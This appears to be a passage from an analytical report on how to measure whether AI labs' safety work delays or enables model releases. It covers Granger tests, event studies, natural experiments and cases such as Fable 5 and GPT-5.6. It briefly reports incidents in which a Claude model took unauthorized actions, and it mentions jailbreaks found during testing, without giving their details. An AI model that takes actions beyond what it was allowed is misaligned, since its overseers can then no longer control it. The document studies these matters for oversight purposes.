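Under an earlier version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips) or after six months of accumulated improvements to trained models. Growth in compute would therefore have triggered evaluations and also helped to produce the next model. Evaluations would then tend to precede stronger models even if they didn't affect those models.

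These revisions matter for a test that covers several years. The same evaluation spending could be a condition of release in 2024 and a routine expense in 2026, so its relation to releases could differ between those years. OpenAI's framework may also change soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

Competitors' releases can also change a developer's release rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk."

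A rival's launch could therefore reduce the safety work OpenAI requires, and it could also make OpenAI hurry for purely commercial reasons. In a test that leaves out rivals' releases, the whole speedup would appear to come from the lighter safety work.

### Staffing that matches the workload

Plans and gates can make safety effort look influential when it isn't. A lab that staffs its evaluations well can produce the opposite error. In this constructed example, the delay of a release depends on the evaluation workload, d, and the evaluation staff, s:

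delay(t) = d(t−1) − s(t−1) + v(t).

All three variables are deviations from their averages, one unit of staff handles one unit of work, and v stands for other causes of delay. If the lab always sets staffing s equal to workload d, the two terms cancel, leaving delay(t) = v(t). Past staffing then doesn't help predict delays, so a Granger test should find nothing. But cutting staff by one unit while the workload stayed the same would still increase the delay by one unit.

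A good thermostat has the same effect on data from a heated house. The furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature barely changes, so fuel use doesn't predict the temperature, even though turning off the furnace would make the house cold.

No regression can separate s and d when they are identical, so adding the workload doesn't help. The analyst needs quarters in which staffing differed from the workload. Suppose that this difference is random with variance 0.1, and that v and the workload each have variance 1. A regression that includes the workload can then recover the true coefficient of −1. But staffing reduces the error variance by only 9 percent, and the analyst would need about 80 quarters for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Without the workload, the coefficient would be about −0.09.

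The result can even have the wrong sign. If the lab sets s equal to k times d, then

delay(t) = (1/k − 1) s(t−1) + v(t).

A lab that adds half a unit of staff for each extra unit of work has k = 0.5, and its coefficient is +1. An analyst would conclude that each unit of staff adds a unit of delay, when it removes one. A lab with k = 2 has a coefficient of −0.5, which has the right sign but is half the right size. Staff have the same effect on delays in both labs, and the coefficients differ only because the staffing rules do.

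Real safety work sometimes grows with the workload almost automatically. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' activity adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) for that activity, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If the ratio were constant, monitoring compute would rise and fall in proportion to the activity it covers. A Granger test on those two series couldn't show what would happen if OpenAI monitored less.

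### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 show how several explanations can apply to one episode. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

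The enabling explanation has good support here. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and, on the same day, launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The version with stronger safeguards got the wider release, so general access seems to have depended on the safeguards.

The delay explanation also fits, since Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April if it had accepted the risk. Both explanations can be true, because Anthropic's safety standard held back general access and its work on safeguards allowed it to meet that standard. A stricter standard would have lengthened the wait, while more people working on safeguards might have shortened it. A single series for safety effort can't separate these effects, especially if a stricter standard leads the lab to hire more people.

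Anthropic may also have acted in anticipation of later releases. The April system card said its findings would inform future releases and their safeguards, so the company was thinking about later models by then. If it had also fixed a June date and chosen safeguards it could finish in time, extra safety staff might have improved the safeguards without bringing the launch forward. Outsiders would need the company's schedule from April to know whether it had done this.

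The case is also a poor guide to future releases. On April 2 Anthropic had revised its policy to say that it might consider a pause even where its formal commitments didn't require one. Because such a pause is a matter of judgment, a similar jump in capability may not lead to a similar restriction next time.

### The order of work after an incident

Pauses can also create misleading patterns. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests after three incidents that it disclosed in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

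The incidents therefore slowed both evaluation and training. If this delayed a later release, a test without a series for incidents would link the delay to reduced evaluation, making it look as if evaluation normally speeds releases up.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Computing for safety work would therefore tend to recover before computing for the company's other research. In weekly data, the recovery in safety work would help to predict the recovery in capability research, even if neither affected the other.

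### Testing time before release

Reports in 2025 described OpenAI doing less safety testing while speeding up its launches. In April, The Decoder cited reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance."

A shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing. Suppose 20 people once took six weeks to run 2,000 tests, and software now runs 20,000 in a week. Safety effort has fallen sharply if measured in days or staff time, but grown tenfold if measured in tests. The software may miss problems that a person would notice, so the number of tests doesn't show which review was better. If the lab now releases models sooner, cutting safety work would appear to speed up releases when effort is measured in days, but expanding it would appear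 to do so when effort is measured in tests.

Testing time also depends on when training ends:

testing time = launch date − date the model is ready for testing.

Suppose a lab plans four weeks of tests and training finishes two weeks late. If the lab keeps its launch date, the testers get only the two weeks that remain, so a short testing period is a sign of slow training. If the lab keeps the full four weeks of tests, the launch moves back and the tests do delay the release. The length of the tests alone doesn't show which kind of lab OpenAI was, but a record of how launch dates and testing periods changed when training ran late would.

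### Publication dates and the dates of the work

Published test results can make safety work appear to come later than it did. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and the result was available at or before launch in just nine of them. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

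A company could have tested a model before launch and published the results months later, so publication dates don't show when testing happened. An analyst who relied on them would conclude that these companies usually test their models after release, because 22 of the 31 results appeared later. A company could also have tested a model and published nothing, a possibility that China Economic Review mentions. Entering the 813 releases as zeros would treat missing information as evidence that the companies did no safety work.

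The count is strong evidence that these companies rarely tell the public about safety tests before a launch. It is too small for a Granger test, since nine early results average one per company over more than five years.

American labs' publication habits create other patterns. OpenAI has said it will publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier release, so the safety findings and the model appear in the same period. A basic Granger test would leave out that link, even though the safety tests took place before the launch. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear on their own schedule and can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

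The jailbreak-finding goal on Anthropic's roadmap has at least four possible dates. The company set the goal on February 19, 2026, and compared its method with bug bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. It finished on October 6 and posted the result on October 19. Fable 5 came out on June 9, so the safety work comes before that release if the analyst uses the date the goal was set, but after it if the analyst uses the completion or publication date.

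An analyst building a time series of safety work should ask the lab when each project began and ended. Without those dates, the analyst knows only that the lab had finished the work by the time it was published.

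## Designs that come closer to showing an effect

To find the effect of safety work on releases, an analyst needs accurate dates for every safety project and an estimate of when the lab would have released its models without that work. Several research designs make this estimate by comparing a lab with itself at other times, with other labs, or with its own earlier plans.

### An event study of model releases

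An event study measures how an outcome changes around a set of dated events, and whether it changes more than around other dates. It needs exact event dates and frequent observations of the outcome. It also assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome regularly happens at the same time as the events.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied the method to AI releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The outcome is the yield, or annual return, on US government bonds. If investors expect AI to make people much richer, or fear that it could kill them, this should affect what they pay today for a bond that matures in 20 years.

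The main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, and a shorter one uses 15 days on each side. Thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, in a period with only about 800 trading days, so the windows overlap heavily. The regression therefore treats each day's change in yield as a sum of contributions from all the releases whose windows include that day:

change in yield on day t = sum of α(t − release date) + error.

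For example, α(−3) is the typical contribution three trading days before a release. Adding the α's across the window gives the total change. This method fully handles the overlap only if every release moves yields in the same way, and Andrews and Farboodi accept that it is an imperfect solution.

Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The study then divided the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

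Because 30 events are a small sample, the study used tests that remain valid with few observations. The permutation test moves each release to a random trading day in the same calendar year and repeats the analysis, 5,000 times in all. The p-value depends on how often the random dates produce a change as large as the one at the real dates. Keeping each release in its own year matters because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025.

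The permutation test assumes that labs don't speed up their releases in response to one another. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes instead that changes in yields are stationary, and it needs so much data from after each release that the study had to leave out every release after July 7, 2025. The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many bonds.

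| Window | All releases, permutation | All releases, time shift | The 17 releases, permutation | The 17 releases, time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one. Other news can affect the results of any study of this kind, and two of the models came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Yields still fell around the 17 releases when the study left out any one, two or three dates, although some of these results lost statistical significance.

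Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see models early. METR, for instance, had GPT-4.5 seven days before its public release. News of a model can therefore spread before its official release date.

The study is about how releases affect investors. It provides no evidence about why a lab released a model on a particular date, so it can't help distinguish between the enabling, delay, response and common-cause explanations.

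### Safety changes as the events

To study the effect of safety effort, the analyst would reverse the method, treating changes in safety effort as the events and releases as the outcome. For example, a lab might open a large evaluation team, or its head of safety might leave suddenly. The analyst would count major releases in the three months after each event, then compare the counts with those for the three months after random dates in the same years.

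A bond has a new yield every trading day, but a lab releases a major model only every few months. Suppose a lab normally releases 0.25 major models a month and has expanded its safety team sharply eight times, and the three-month periods after each expansion don't overlap. If the expansions had no effect, the analyst would expect six releases in those 24 months. The analyst could conclude at the 5 percent level that expansions slow releases only if there were one or none. If the expansions cut the release rate in half, there would be that few releases about 20 percent of the time.

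Random timing is also much less plausible here. Labs have little reason to plan releases around the bond market, but they do plan safety hiring around releases, and a permutation test can't distinguish that planning from an effect. The analyst would need changes that surprised the lab, which are probably very rare.

Forecasts of release dates could be observed every day, which is more often than labs release models. If a platform such as Metaculus asked when a lab would release its next major model, an analyst could measure how far the median date moved after an unexpected change in the lab's safety team. That would show how forecasters expect safety work to affect releases, though they could be wrong.

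### What a natural experiment requires

A natural experiment is a change imposed from outside, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, that an analyst can use to estimate an effect. It answers the question of what happens to releases when something other than the lab's own plans changes its safety effort:

effect per unit of safety effort = change in release date / change in safety effort.

The outside change must be independent of the lab's plans, alter safety effort, and affect the release date only through that effort. Suppose a new rule requires a 30-day government review, and a lab hires 15 evaluators to prepare for it. Their faster testing saves 9 days, so the launch comes 21 days late. Dividing 21 by 15 suggests that each evaluator delays the launch by 1.4 days, when each one saves 0.6 days.

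### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit initial access to GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 and opened the model to the public on July 9, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

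The request was only partly independent of OpenAI's plans. The company said a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models, so the request probably changed the schedule. But OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and the government acted because of security concerns. A model that raises such concerns might have needed longer testing anyway, so comparing its launch with a weaker model's could exaggerate the effect of the request. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary.

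The delay may not equal the 13 days between preview and public launch. OpenAI might have planned either to open the model to everyone on June 26 or to run a short preview anyway. A launch plan dated before the request would show which.

It is also unclear how much the request changed OpenAI's safety effort. OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system before the preview, and would continue testing during it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, also tested the model, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The clearest addition was therefore the government's testing, supported by some OpenAI staff time. The request also held back public access directly, so the case can't show how extra safety work by OpenAI would have affected the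 release date.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 more clearly came from outside the company. Three days after the model's release on June 9, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day suspension. Anthropic had disputed the order, according to Fortune.

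An order that a lab opposes can still depend on the lab's safety work. The government reportedly acted after Amazon found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A lab with weaker safeguards is more likely to receive such an order, so comparing labs that did and didn't receive one would partly compare weak safeguards with strong ones.

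The order did change safety effort. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, though The Decoder reports that it also flags more harmless requests. But Fable 5 was already public when this work began, so the work can't have affected the original release date. The classifier may have helped bring the model back, which would fit the enabling explanation, but the order had also caused the model's withdrawal.

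The date of Anthropic's next release would be a more informative outcome to study. If engineers left other projects to build the classifier, a later model might have been delayed, and an analyst with Anthropic's launch plans from early June could check. But the order could also have delayed that model without diverting engineers. A letter from the commerce secretary reportedly says that Anthropic agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases, and that collaboration could itself cause a delay.

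### The December 31 deadline

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An analyst might hope to compare the companies' releases before and after these deadlines.

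The companies helped create these commitments, so the change is not fully external. The deadlines implement an accord that six company leaders and President Trump signed on September 29. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. A company is more likely to sign if the promised work fits its existing plans.

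The amount of new safety work is also uncertain, because a company that already has a safety team may only have to rename it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract in December and receive no audit until summer.

The common deadline is also a problem because anything else that happens in January will affect the same six companies. If their releases slow down, the cause could be the audits, a shortage of chips or the timing of their previous launches. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, should end around January 11 whatever its auditor does.

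Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the leaders agreed to the accord but didn't sign it, so they are possible comparison companies. However, both run other labs' models on their cloud services, so any delay at those labs would have some effect on them too. Two companies is also a very small comparison group. There are 28 ways to choose two companies out of eight, so even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 28 chance of occurring if signing made no difference. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 3.6 percent for a one-sided test and 7.1 percent for a two-sided test.

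Staggered deadlines would be much more informative. If the government randomly assigned four of eight companies to hire auditors in January and the other four in July, the second group would serve as a comparison for six months. There are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be about 1.4 percent. An analyst could also rank the current six companies by how much new safety work the accord requires of each. But the companies that have to add the most probably differ from the others in many ways that also affect releases.

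### Difference-in-differences and rivals' reactions

Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changed at a lab that altered its safety effort with how it changed over the same period at a lab that didn't. The same outcome must be measured at both labs before and after the alteration. In this constructed example, the outcome is the average number of days from the end of training to general release.

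| Lab | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which doubles its evaluation staff | 80 days | 70 days | −10 days |
| B, which keeps its staff the same | 75 days | 55 days | −20 days |

The estimated effect is −10 − (−20) = +10 days. Lab A became 10 days faster, but the estimate is that the extra evaluators delayed its releases by 10 days, assuming that lab A would otherwise have become 20 days faster, as lab B did.

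Economists call this assumption parallel trends. An analyst can check whether the two labs' release times moved together in earlier years, though this doesn't guarantee that they would have kept doing so. For example, one lab might have automated its tests that year.

The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on so few releases. If release times vary by about 15 days from model to model and each average in the table covers three models, the standard error is about 17 days, much larger than the 10-day effect.

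The method assumes that lab A's safety hiring doesn't affect lab B. Competition can break that assumption, and better data wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose lab B saw lab A hiring evaluators, expected it to slow down, and cut 8 days from its own schedule to get ahead. Without that reaction, lab B's release time would have fallen by 12 days, so the estimated delay of 10 days at lab A is five times the real effect of 2 days.

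The error can also go the other way. Suppose lab B expected less competition and took 6 days longer than it otherwise would have. Without that reaction, its release time would have fallen by 26 days, so the real delay at lab A would be 16 days.

The events of June and July 2026 show how hard it is to find a lab unaffected by its rivals' restrictions. The suspension of Fable 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 overlapped for several days, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can serve as an unrestricted comparison for the other. SpaceXAI and Meta both launched models in the week of GPT-5.6's public release, according to the Center for AI Safety. The two companies may have set those dates long before, or they may have timed their launches around OpenAI's, in which case they can't serve as comparisons either.

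Comparing two models from the same lab avoids part of this problem if a safety rule covers only one of them. The GPT-5.6 series doesn't allow this comparison, because OpenAI put the two smaller models through the same limited preview as the flagship.

### Using interventions to detect hidden confounding

A difference between labs can also help an analyst judge whether a Granger result reflects a real influence or a hidden common cause. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies data from several environments, which could be regions, factories or AI labs. A hidden cause that works the same way in every environment produces a relation as consistent as a real influence would. Analysts often trust a relation more if it appears in every environment, but adding environments doesn't rule out this kind of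 hidden cause.

Their method, GRACE, looks for an intervention that changes the relation in some environments. For one lagged link, the coefficient that the analyst sees in environment k is

a(k) = W + Γ + Δ(k),

where W is the real influence, Γ is the contribution of the hidden cause, and Δ(k) is the change that an intervention makes in that environment. If every Δ is zero, the analyst can't separate W from Γ.

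Suppose the coefficient of safety hiring on releases is −0.3 at five labs, combining a real influence of −0.4 with a contribution of +0.1 from unmeasured compute. One lab then takes away its safety team's power to hold back a launch. The real influence at that lab drops to zero and the coefficient becomes +0.1, while the other four labs stay at −0.3. If a hidden cause explained the whole relation, the rule change would have made no difference. The contrast therefore shows that safety hiring has a real influence, but the −0.3 at the other labs doesn't measure its size because it still includes the contribution of compute.

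GRACE can be used without knowing in advance which lab changed. It assumes that most coefficients are equal and looks for exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' proof that it works for a given link therefore assumes that an intervention changes that link in at least one environment but fewer than half, and that the change is large enough. In a simulation with five environments, they cut a true coefficient of 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. The method estimated the shared coefficient at 0.49 when one environment had changed and 0.36 when two had. With three changed, the estimate fell to 0.07 because the altered environments were the majority.

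The intervention has to change how strongly safety effort affects releases. A rule that only makes a lab hire more evaluators changes the amount of safety effort instead. The auditor deadline might qualify if the auditors gained the power to stop a launch, but it would then affect six of the eight companies in the comparison, and the method requires fewer than half. Comparing a single lab before and after a rule change wouldn't meet this condition either, because the change affects one of the two environments, which is exactly half.

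The proof also assumes linear relations, unlimited data and a hidden cause whose contribution is the same in every environment. AI labs probably violate the last assumption. If a lab changed its release rules in the same year that it opened several data centers, the contribution of compute could change too, and GRACE might wrongly indicate a real influence. The method also assumes that an intervention changes only existing links. A rule that gave safety staff influence for the first time at one lab would therefore mislead the analyst about the other labs.

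Short records seriously limit this design too. If each lab's coefficient has a standard error of 0.16, as in the earlier regression on 16 quarters, the difference between one lab and the average of four others has a standard error of about 0.18. The change of 0.4 in the example would barely be significant, and only after four years under the new rule.

GRACE recovered every link correctly in the main simulations, which fit its assumptions. On data from a chemical plant, with faults standing in for interventions, it scored 0.44 out of 1 for identifying the real links, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary Granger test. This was a large improvement, but GRACE was still far from reliable, even with 33 variables, 960 observations and 21 kinds of fault.

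### Records of launch decisions

The designs above use patterns in releases to infer the effect of safety work. A lab's internal records can show more directly, though more narrowly, whether a particular finding moved a particular launch. Besides the dated launch plans already described, the analyst needs a log of when evaluators reported the finding and a record of the decision that followed. The method assumes that staff kept complete records as events happened.

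A constructed example shows what such records might contain.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The lab plans to launch on April 14 |
| March 28 | Evaluators report a serious jailbreak |
| March 30 | Executives postpone the launch until the lab fixes the jailbreak |
| April 20 | The operations team reports that the servers for the launch will be ready on May 1 |
| May 4 | Evaluators confirm the fix |
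| May 6 | The lab launches the model |

The launch came 22 days late, and the executives gave the jailbreak as the reason. But the servers wouldn't have been ready until May 1, so finding the jailbreak delayed the launch by only 5 days. An analyst who saw only the safety team's records would overstate the effect of finding it.

GPT-5.6 is the closest public case to this example. In testing before its public release, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, for the model's cyber capabilities "within hours." According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI said it addressed them before the release. This is good evidence that a safety finding changed the model or its safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the finding changed the release date.

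The government's request makes that harder to determine. Suppose the fix took 8 days and OpenAI finished it during the 13 days of limited access. The fix would then have caused no extra delay, but without the request it might have postponed the launch by 8 days. To find out, an analyst would need the dates of the institute's report, OpenAI's fix and any retest, along with the launch plan as it stood before each.

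Interviews can fill gaps in the records. The analyst should speak separately to evaluators, product managers and the executives who approved the launch, and ask each what would have happened without the finding. Safety staff may exaggerate their influence, while executives may blame a missed deadline on caution. An account is more credible if it goes against the speaker's interests or matches a message sent before the decision.

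The analyst should examine every serious finding, including those that changed nothing. If a lab recorded 40 serious findings and five delayed a launch, someone who studied only the five best-known cases could conclude that such findings usually delay launches, when only one in eight did.

Even complete records would miss some of the influence of safety work. If a lab always reserves six weeks for testing, the tests may lengthen every schedule without moving any planned date. Engineers may also fix a problem early because they know evaluators will look for it, and the log will then contain no finding. Internal records therefore give better evidence about individual launches than about a lab's overall safety spending.

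Outsiders rarely see such records, but the auditors under the September accord might. They are to assess whether each company's internal controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to evaluate their reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor who also received every dated launch plan could check whether safety findings had changed launch dates. The company could keep the plans confidential but let the auditor publish each year how many launch dates had changed because of a safety finding, and by how many days.
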